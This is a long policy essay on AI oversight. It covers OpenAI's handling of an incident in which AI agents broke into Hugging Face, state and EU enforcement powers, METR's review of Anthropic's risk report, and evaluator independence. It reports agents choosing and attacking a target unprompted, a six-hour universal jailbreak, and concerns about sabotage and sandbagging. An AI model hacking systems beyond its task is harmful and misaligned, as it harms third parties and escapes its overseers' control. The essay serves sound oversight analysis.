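- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

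At that level, OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to qualify (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a review.

The break-in did not establish the first condition. Johnston pointed out that "all severity levels" might require a more serious exploit, such as one that takes over the core of an operating system. The break-in fits the second condition much better, because the agents chose Hugging Face without being told to attack it, found new flaws and combined them into an attack that lasted several days. But one could still dispute whether Hugging Face was well defended, since the agents started with exposed credentials, and whether the combined work of many agents counts as the capability of one model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness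 Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already called the High threshold "pretty vague" and said the Critical one sounded "extremely high". More testing could not have settled the matter without a definition of a well-defended target or a new strategy.

OpenAI eventually applied the Critical label to a different model, Astra, which had not taken part in the break-in. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in the upcoming model. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tried it on 20 more recent ones, and the model used two flaws that nobody had previously discovered.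 In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It had promised to review the incident under its framework, but its August and September posts give no rating for the research model that led the break-in. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not given the research model that rating.

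The promised halt was only partial. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It held back its largest run for longer while smaller work continued, then restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The company also tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. These measures were expensive and may have been sufficient, but the 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI had written that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still describing the revision as future work. The Next Web reports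 that OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July.

### What California can enforce

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so the Midas Project could complain publicly but could not sue OpenAI under this law.

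Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public action under SB 53 seems to have followed.

If the attorney general sued, the parties might first have to argue about which document is legally binding. Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in February and as voluntary in July. OpenAI has since designated a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. That document defines its top two levels of hacking ability much as the Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical, but it does not attach the disputed safeguard to either level. It is unclear whether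 OpenAI had adopted this document by February. If it had, the company could have violated the Preparedness Framework without violating SB 53, unless it also misled the public about the risk.

SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but most of its definition concerns deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already happened. The closest category covers a model that uses deception to defeat its developer's controls, but only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, so that developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents. It made the request in the last days of the legislative session,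 after opposing an earlier version of the law and not supporting SB 53 until the governor signed it.

Other states relied on older laws. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely.

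The letter was a warning, not a lawsuit or a ruling. It put the burden of proof on OpenAI, which was fair after such a failure of containment. But OpenAI identified Astra as Critical through tests of this kind, so stopping them altogether would have left everyone ignorant of what the next model could do. A demand for better containment and outside supervision would have dealt with the danger and let the tests continue.

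New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, whose job will include reading these frameworks before an incident happens. Illinois will go further by requiring independent audits from 2028. However, a shorter deadline would have made no difference in July if the break-in did not count as a reportable incident.

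### The European procedure

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority more ways to examine a developer's judgement. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models and applies stricter duties to those that pose "systemic risk". A dispute could go through the following steps:

1. **Classification (Articles 51 and 52).** The law presumes that a model has the capabilities for systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to substantiate the argument, and if it fails, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons.
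2. **An outside warning (Article 90).** A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons, but does not have to prove the danger.
3. **Documents (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the developer's technical documentation, including its test results, and any other information it needs to check compliance.
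4. **Testing (Article 92).** If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including source code.
5. **Measures and fines (Articles 93 and 101).** The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds documents or refuses access. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

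For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only a year later. The Commission therefore could not have used these powers when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex or when its models broke into Hugging Face. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A regulation of March 2025 provides for a panel of up to 60 experts, and the Act leaves the detailed procedures for tests and fines to further implementing rules. OpenAI's public posts on the break-in and on Astra mention no alert, demand for documents or test by the Commission.

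If a similar dispute arose now, the AI Office could ask for the internal safeguards report that OpenAI summarised in its system card, and could have experts test the model's autonomy. Systemic-risk status would give the Commission the right to check how the developer had classified the model, but would not settle whether the model was High or Critical. The Commission may have less power over a model like the one that led the break-in, because the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release that one.

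The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out in more detail how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI has presented its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary the Code requires. Signatories agree to test their models with enough elicitation to avoid underestimating their capabilities and to match what realistic attackers could achieve. They must also guard against models that deliberately underperform. Finally, they must have qualified independent evaluators examine a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

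Outside tests will be of limited use if evaluators have too little time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that the time for testing a model before release had fallen from about five weeks to as little as five days. Evaluators would have found it hard to answer February's autonomy question in five days, because CAISI saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making new findings after tens of hours on one kind of task.

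### Who has to prove what

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that part was not precise enough and would be rewritten. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

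| Rules | Who has to prove what | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI decides how much doubt is enough | Safeguards or a halt, which OpenAI enforces |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general must prove a violation in court | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, classification | Above the computing limit, the developer must show that its model is an exception | Stricter duties |
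| EU AI Act, penalties | The Commission must establish a violation, subject to review by the court | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government must show a court an imminent risk of catastrophe | The model is blocked |

Blocking a safe model does far more harm than inspecting one unnecessarily, so it is reasonable to require more evidence for a block than for an inspection. The European procedure roughly follows this principle, since suspicion is enough for an alert but a fine requires proof of a violation.

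The difficulty with the draft bill is the word "imminent". Capability tests can show that a model is able to do something catastrophic, but they rarely show that anyone is about to use it that way. OpenAI's evidence that Astra was Critical would probably not have met that standard, because it showed only what the model could do in a test. In early July a court would have had even less evidence. The best evidence of danger was on a message board inside OpenAI's systems, and the executives responsible for the response did not yet know it existed.

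## METR's reviews and the independence of outside evaluators

OpenAI's own staff and board made every ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic was meanwhile trying an arrangement in which METR reviewed parts of its risk reports and published the results. In one section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The fear is that a model able to do research without people could advance work on more powerful AI, or on weapons, faster than anyone could respond. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

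### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, and concluded that the risk from automated research of any kind was low. Its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

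The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even if everyone chose it, the result could not show that the chance was very low.

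Five of the 16 participants had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. Because Anthropic followed up with people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-ups were likely to make the result more reassuring. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

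The survey's wording also favoured reassuring answers. The crucial question appeared in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overrated the model, which would support the company's conclusion. But METR's objection would still hold, because a survey of people who misjudge how much AI helps them is poor evidence whichever way they err.

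There were also two gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had not explained why automating AI research would become dangerous sooner than automating biology or hacking. METR thought this likely, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in each field. Anthropic had also considered only full automation, although a model could speed up research dangerously without replacing every researcher. If AI does a share *a* of the work on a project almost instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace, the project runs 1 / (1 − *a*) times as fast. That is ten times as fast if people keep only a tenth of the work. The real gain would be smaller because experiments take computing time, but it could still be dangerous.

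### What METR could see and what Anthropic could block

Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research. The team could question staff in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic sent examples of the model's mistakes. METR also drew on an earlier review, for which it had read five passages missing from the public version of another report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found the public summaries generally consistent with the private material it saw, a comparison ordinary readers could not make.

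METR and Anthropic had a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication but removed nothing. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR disclosed this veto power and said it hoped to eliminate it. A veto can distort the public record even if the developer never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a draft to get it published. Anthropic did let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so they could have noticed if it never appeared.

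METR sent its list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. One version covered the report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make two expected corrections, acknowledging the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections removed one significant and one minor objection, but left the weaknesses of the survey and the reasoning. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the version covering the uncorrected report. That was good advice, because a reader who saw only the other version would not learn that an outsider had caught the miscount.

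METR had better terms in another project, which it began in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine confidential evidence about AI agents working inside the companies. According to a repost of the announcement by METR (2026), each company could decide which of its confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR said that, except where noted, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. With such a statement, readers can learn whether the redactions matter without seeing the redacted material.

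### Separate rulings on the argument and the conclusion

METR gave separate ratings for the reasoning behind each main claim and for the claim itself:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not very close to doing so | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
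| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

Because METR had other evidence, it could agree with conclusions that Anthropic had not established. METR had measured the length of the programming tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field.

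An example with invented numbers shows how both verdicts can be right. Suppose a model initially has a 10% chance of being dangerously capable. A reassuring survey result has a 95% chance of occurring if the model is safe and, because the questions are loaded, a 50% chance if it is dangerous. That result lowers the chance of danger only to about 5.5%. If the outside evidence is twenty times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one, the chance falls further, to about 0.3%. The risk is then very low, but the developer's report accounts for little of the reduction.

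METR published both its agreement with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 and its criticism of the survey behind it. Without the criticism, Anthropic could have used the same kind of survey for its next model, when the answer might be wrong. But readers who saw only the criticism might have concluded that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. Meta's conclusion from its 2024 cyber tests was also probably correct, though the tests could not support it.

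The distinction matters most before a release, when nobody yet has the months of uneventful public use that can reassure a reviewer in May. METR (2026) had relied on the same kind of evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use.

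METR did not keep its two verdicts entirely separate. It reserved the label "critical" for a flaw serious enough to make it disagree with the conclusion, and did not give any flaw that label. But it wrote that without outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have called some flaws critical. An argument can therefore get a milder rating because the reviewer has other evidence for its conclusion. A stricter method would be to grade the argument on its own before considering the other evidence.

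### Payment and the FrontierMath benchmark

METR's reviews depended on an invitation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal arrangement, in which developers either agree to an outside evaluation or commission and pay for one. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

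FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how payment can damage trust even if nobody cheats. Epoch AI, the research group that later compared the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, announced the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until December, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

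Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for openness. The funding does not show that o3's score was false, but people first judged the benchmark without knowing that the company with the best score had paid for it and seen the answers. Prompt disclosure would have told them this. Preventing an advantage from seeing the answers requires questions that the developer cannot see, and Epoch AI said it would hold some back for this purpose.

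An evaluator can also receive a developer's payments through another part of its business. In September 2026, under public pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with "employee-like" privileges. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Accenture also helps other companies adopt Anthropic's models, so a harsh evaluation could put that business at risk as well as the evaluation contract.

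### Access, time and GPT-5.5

A government evaluator still depends on a developer for access, even though it doesn't need the developer's fees. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI tested the model's hacking ability and the safeguards meant to keep the public from using that ability. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request.

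OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version of the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI was unable to verify the final version. The public therefore had independent evidence that an earlier version failed, but only OpenAI's account of the version it released.

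OpenAI may well have fixed the fault. It monitored users and banned suspicious accounts, which could stop an attacker who got past the refusals. But blocking known jailbreaks doesn't show how long experts would need to find another. Another six hours of testing by the same people would have been a useful start, and a failure to break the safeguards in sixty hours would have been much better evidence. Transformer also pointed out that OpenAI had no obligation to follow UK AISI's advice, whatever the tests showed.

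Evaluators often have little time to repeat a test. Axios reported testing windows as short as five days. Such short windows make it more likely that a developer will change the product after outside testing ends. METR's review of a single section took more than seven weeks from its official start to the finished versions, and involved no new tests of the model.

Developers can also choose not to ask for an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. When the August 2026 report came out, Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one. An evaluator that expects to depend on future invitations has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if nobody threatens to exclude it.

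### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on the developer's staff, who know which logs exist and which official answers are incomplete. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the conflicting reasons the two sides gave.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had to do with safety or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

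Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

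The two accounts could both be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who have embarrassed it. OpenAI has not released the messages, the policy or records of how it handled similar breaches, which would help show what happened. The available evidence does not establish either retaliation or a breach serious enough to justify dismissal.

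Even if OpenAI was right, its employees now have reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. Clearer terms would have helped, such as a written agreement that lists what staff may share, names someone who can quickly approve anything else, and protects employees who answer in good faith. METR had a partial version of this with Anthropic, in which a named group could discuss confidential documents with staff in one channel.

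### Evaluators' own interests

Kalkar and colleagues report that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and that the two groups often share social circles and ideas about which dangers matter. Evaluators who used to work for a developer know where to look for problems, but they may hesitate to embarrass old colleagues, or may want to settle scores.

Governments have the same difficulty. In April 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, then reversed the decision as he was starting the job. Transformer reported that the post would go instead to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Excluding everyone who has worked at a leading developer removes one conflict of interest, but it also rules out many of the people best able to judge the evidence.

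Evaluators can also gain from an alarming result, because it attracts donors, press coverage and support for compulsory testing, while a reassuring one rarely does. A company like AISLE can gain customers by playing down a rival's model. Short sellers have a more direct stake in a damaging finding, because they profit when a company's share price falls. METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion counts for more because it went against any interest METR might have had in raising alarm. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators no more for finding more failures and no less for an unfavourable verdict. All four have an interest too, since they are affiliated with a foundation for independent AI evaluation and argue for a large, compulsory market for such work.

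### AEF-1 and AVERI

Evaluators have tried to agree on shared terms so that none of them has to negotiate alone. Public-interest groups formed the AI Evaluator Forum, and the notice for Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* promised a new standard at the launch. The standard, *AEF-1*, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues cite it on two problems already described, limited access and very short deadlines, and on the need to see a system's intermediate states as well as its final answers.

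A shared minimum standard helps because a developer can otherwise choose whichever evaluator demands least. It works only if evaluators will refuse a job or tell readers which conditions a developer did not meet. Evaluators wrote the standard and cannot make a developer accept it.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants evaluators to examine entire AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Fortune (2026) put it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper connected with the launch, defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information and would examine models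 used only inside the company, its information security and the way it makes safety decisions.

This scope would cover problems that tests of a finished model miss. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, an auditor of OpenAI could have asked whether anyone was monitoring its hacking tests, and the answer would have been more useful than another test score.

The paper grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of a system over a limited time. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Readers could use these levels to judge how much confidence to place in an audit. METR's review was thorough, but it had to trust Anthropic's summaries of the survey follow-ups, and a favourable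 verdict reached that way should carry less weight than one based on original records.

AVERI has its own ties to the industry. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies who, Brundage said, "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Donations from employees are different from donations from developers, but employees often hold shares, so AVERI should disclose who gave what. The same report suggests that insurers and business customers could demand audits before any law requires them.

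### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Outsiders can test a released model without an invitation, but this may break the developer's terms of use. To check whether a model helps with hacking, an evaluator has to ask it for that help, and the developer can respond by closing the account or threatening to sue. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts called for legal protection for outside evaluators.

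Under such protection, often called a safe harbour, researchers who followed rules published in advance, avoided private data and reported serious flaws responsibly would keep their accounts and face no lawsuit. A developer can offer this voluntarily but can also withdraw it, so a law would protect researchers better. Protected researchers need no contract with the developer, so the developer gets no veto over their results. However, the protection does not give them access to unreleased models or to versions with the safeguards switched off.

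A federal proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would give evaluators much broader immunity. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would have CAISI license organisations to assess frontier models and would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would stop a developer from using a lawsuit to punish an honest verdict, but it would also shield an evaluator that carelessly approved a dangerous model. Unlicensed researchers would get no protection, and CAISI would choose the evaluators while also promoting the American AI industry.

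### Illinois and the lesson from finance

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring outside review. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have their catastrophic risks independently audited every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies.

The law does not name an authority to decide which auditors qualify, so developers will presumably choose their own. It also does not specify how an auditor can be financially independent of the company that pays it. Annual audits may also come late. Leading developers release a model about every two months, so five or six could appear between audits.

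In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which lets a state agency designate qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use them. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would both license evaluators through the Commerce Department and require assessments by them every six months. In Europe, the voluntary Code of Practice already calls for qualified independent evaluators, but the European Commission was still asking experts in June what independence should mean (*Call for participants*, 2026).

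An AI developer that can keep unfavourable results private could try one evaluator after another until it gets a favourable result. Banks could do this before the 2008 crisis with the credit rating agencies they paid to rate their securities. If each of three agencies independently has a 30% chance of giving a bad security the top rating, a bank willing to try all three has a 66% chance of getting that rating from at least one (1 − 0.7³).

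| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The bank selling the security | The bank |
| Audits of US public companies | The company | A committee of its independent directors |
| "Skilled person" reviews in UK finance | The reviewed firm | The regulator or the firm |
| Illinois's AI audits | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
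| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | Developers, through a compulsory fee | A separate fund administrator |

American companies still pay their own auditors, so the conflict of interest remains there too. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress passed rules to limit it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and requires the leading partners on an audit to rotate. If a company hires a member of its audit team into a top finance job, it must wait before using that audit firm again. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work. Public companies and brokers must fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. Similar rules for AI would make it hard for Accenture to evaluate Anthropic while also doing business with it, and would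 limit how quickly staff could move between an evaluator and a developer.

Kalkar and colleagues propose going further than American auditing law does. Developers would pay into a fund, and an administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would assign the work. Evaluators would bid with a plan stating the question, methods and evidence needed. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict, but could not pick a friendlier one. An arbitrator would settle disputes between developer and evaluator over access. The evaluator could also conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not pass by withholding documents.

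Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a voluntary version, in which the Frontier Model Forum would start a shared fund with money from its members. That could begin sooner because it needs no law, but developers set up the forum, and members could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory fund is the better design for audits that the law requires. Its main difficulty is the shortage of qualified evaluators. Until there are more, the administrator would often have to choose among the few groups that developers already invite.

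## Vulnerability disclosure: the St. Jude and AMD disputes

Evaluators such as METR usually need an invitation from the developer, but a security researcher can often buy a product, take it apart and report a flaw without permission. Technology companies have therefore spent decades arguing with outsiders about whether reported flaws are real. The security field has developed routines for settling these disputes, and has also had to apply them when the accuser stood to make money.

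### From private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure usually works as follows:

1. A researcher privately reports the flaw to the vendor, the company or project responsible for the product. A good report includes a proof of concept, a small program that exploits the flaw.
2. The vendor runs the program and decides whether the problem is a security flaw and how serious it is. Security teams call this triage.
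3. The vendor prepares a fix.
4. The vendor and the researcher publish the flaw on an agreed date.

If the vendor ignores the report or threatens to sue, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that a coordinator can act as a neutral third party or pass on a report without revealing who wrote it. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre tries to verify a report before contacting the vendor. It turns down some valid reports because they are minor or it lacks the time.

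Without a deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by continuing to argue about it. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor has a fix. It may move the date if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the fix requires changing an established standard. Anthropic disclosed the attack on HAWK in a similar way, telling the scheme's designers in June and the public in late July.

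Some projects no longer think the private stage is worthwhile for small flaws. Since 26 October 2026, curl has required people to report low- or medium-severity flaws publicly, as Stenberg announced on his blog.

### How the CVE catalogue handles disagreement

Publication usually includes an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw a number so that people know they are discussing the same one. Nearly 500 organisations can assign these numbers, and many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products.

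The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) usually give the vendor the first chance to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability. The accused company therefore rules on its own product, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. If the flaw is public and the vendor declines to assign it a CVE number or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a root must decide. If the flaw is private, the person who reported it can open a dispute. Under the rules, an organisation that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number, because people need a way to discuss the issue.

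A published record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation when people disagree about it. The CVE Program (2022) set out an appeals process that it has since revised. An objector first wrote to the organisation that owned the record, which had three business days to acknowledge the objection and normally five more to rule on it. The objector could then appeal to that organisation's root, to a top-level root such as MITRE (the non-profit that helps run the catalogue), and finally to a Council of Roots, which could decline the case. If the objection was valid but the owner would not change the record, a body called a CNA of last resort added the tag and the reasons. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) reported a revision in July 2025, after users complained that the process felt like a "black box".

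In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted the disputed records. Of about 40,480 records for 2025, 120 were tagged as disputed in early January 2026, and the programme had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. For 2024, 105 were tagged and 82 withdrawn, so the share of disputed records that are withdrawn varies a good deal from year to year. The counts don't show how often objectors were right, because they leave out records that lost the tag and disputes that ended before publication.

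A dispute over curl ended before publication. A researcher found that curl could accept the wrong website's certificate if the address began with a dot. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to call it a vulnerability, because such addresses do not work on the ordinary internet and an attacker would mostly need access to the victim's machine. The researcher appealed to MITRE. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* recounts that MITRE contacted curl about its reasons in February, May and June 2026, then ruled in curl's favour on 24 June.

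Everyone agreed on what the code did, but they disagreed about whether such an unlikely danger deserved a CVE number. Stenberg argued that a false alarm would create a lot of needless work, because curl runs in roughly thirty billion installations and security teams all over the world have to react to each new CVE number.

The vendor does not always win. In another recent case the CVE Board noted, the organisation that had raised the dispute on a researcher's behalf eventually published the record itself. The Board has also discussed what to do about disputes that never end. According to its minutes, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred to show users both sides. Showing both sides suits a catalogue, because each user can decide whether to install a patch, but it is less suitable for the release of an AI model, which is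 one decision for everybody.

### St. Jude Medical and the short seller

The security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, an American manufacturer. In 2016 it took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, instead of reporting them privately to St. Jude. A short seller that sells a million borrowed shares at $80 each and buys them back after a 5% fall earns $4 million before costs. MedSec's pay depended partly on the success of Muddy Waters' trade against St. Jude.

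Coordinated disclosure would have spoiled the trade, because St. Jude could have prepared a fix and a reply before investors heard about the vulnerabilities. MedSec instead said it avoided coordinated disclosure because St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have suppressed a private report. But a coordinator could have addressed that worry, since CERT/CC's disclosure deadline applies whether or not the vendor cooperates.

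In August, Muddy Waters published its report, claiming that attackers could use Merlin@home, a home transmitter that collects data from the implants, to make the implants malfunction or to drain their batteries. It also predicted that St. Jude could lose close to half its revenue for about two years. Muddy Waters left out the details needed to carry out an attack, which protected patients but kept outsiders from checking the claims. St. Jude denied them and sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation.

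Muddy Waters had presented a screen of error messages as evidence that an attack had crashed an implant. Researchers at the University of Michigan then got the same messages from an implant that nobody had attacked, because its leads were not connected as they would be in a patient. They concluded that the evidence was inconclusive, not that the claim was false. MedSec's demonstration had no control run without the attack to show whether the messages would appear anyway.

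On 9 January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that the devices had vulnerabilities, as Fornell (2017) reported in *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude’s Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter*. An attacker could use the transmitter to run down an implant's battery or deliver inappropriate pacing or shocks. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* credits MedSec with finding a flaw in the transmitter's communications. St. Jude, which was suing MedSec, validated and fixed the flaw, and an outside firm checked the fix.

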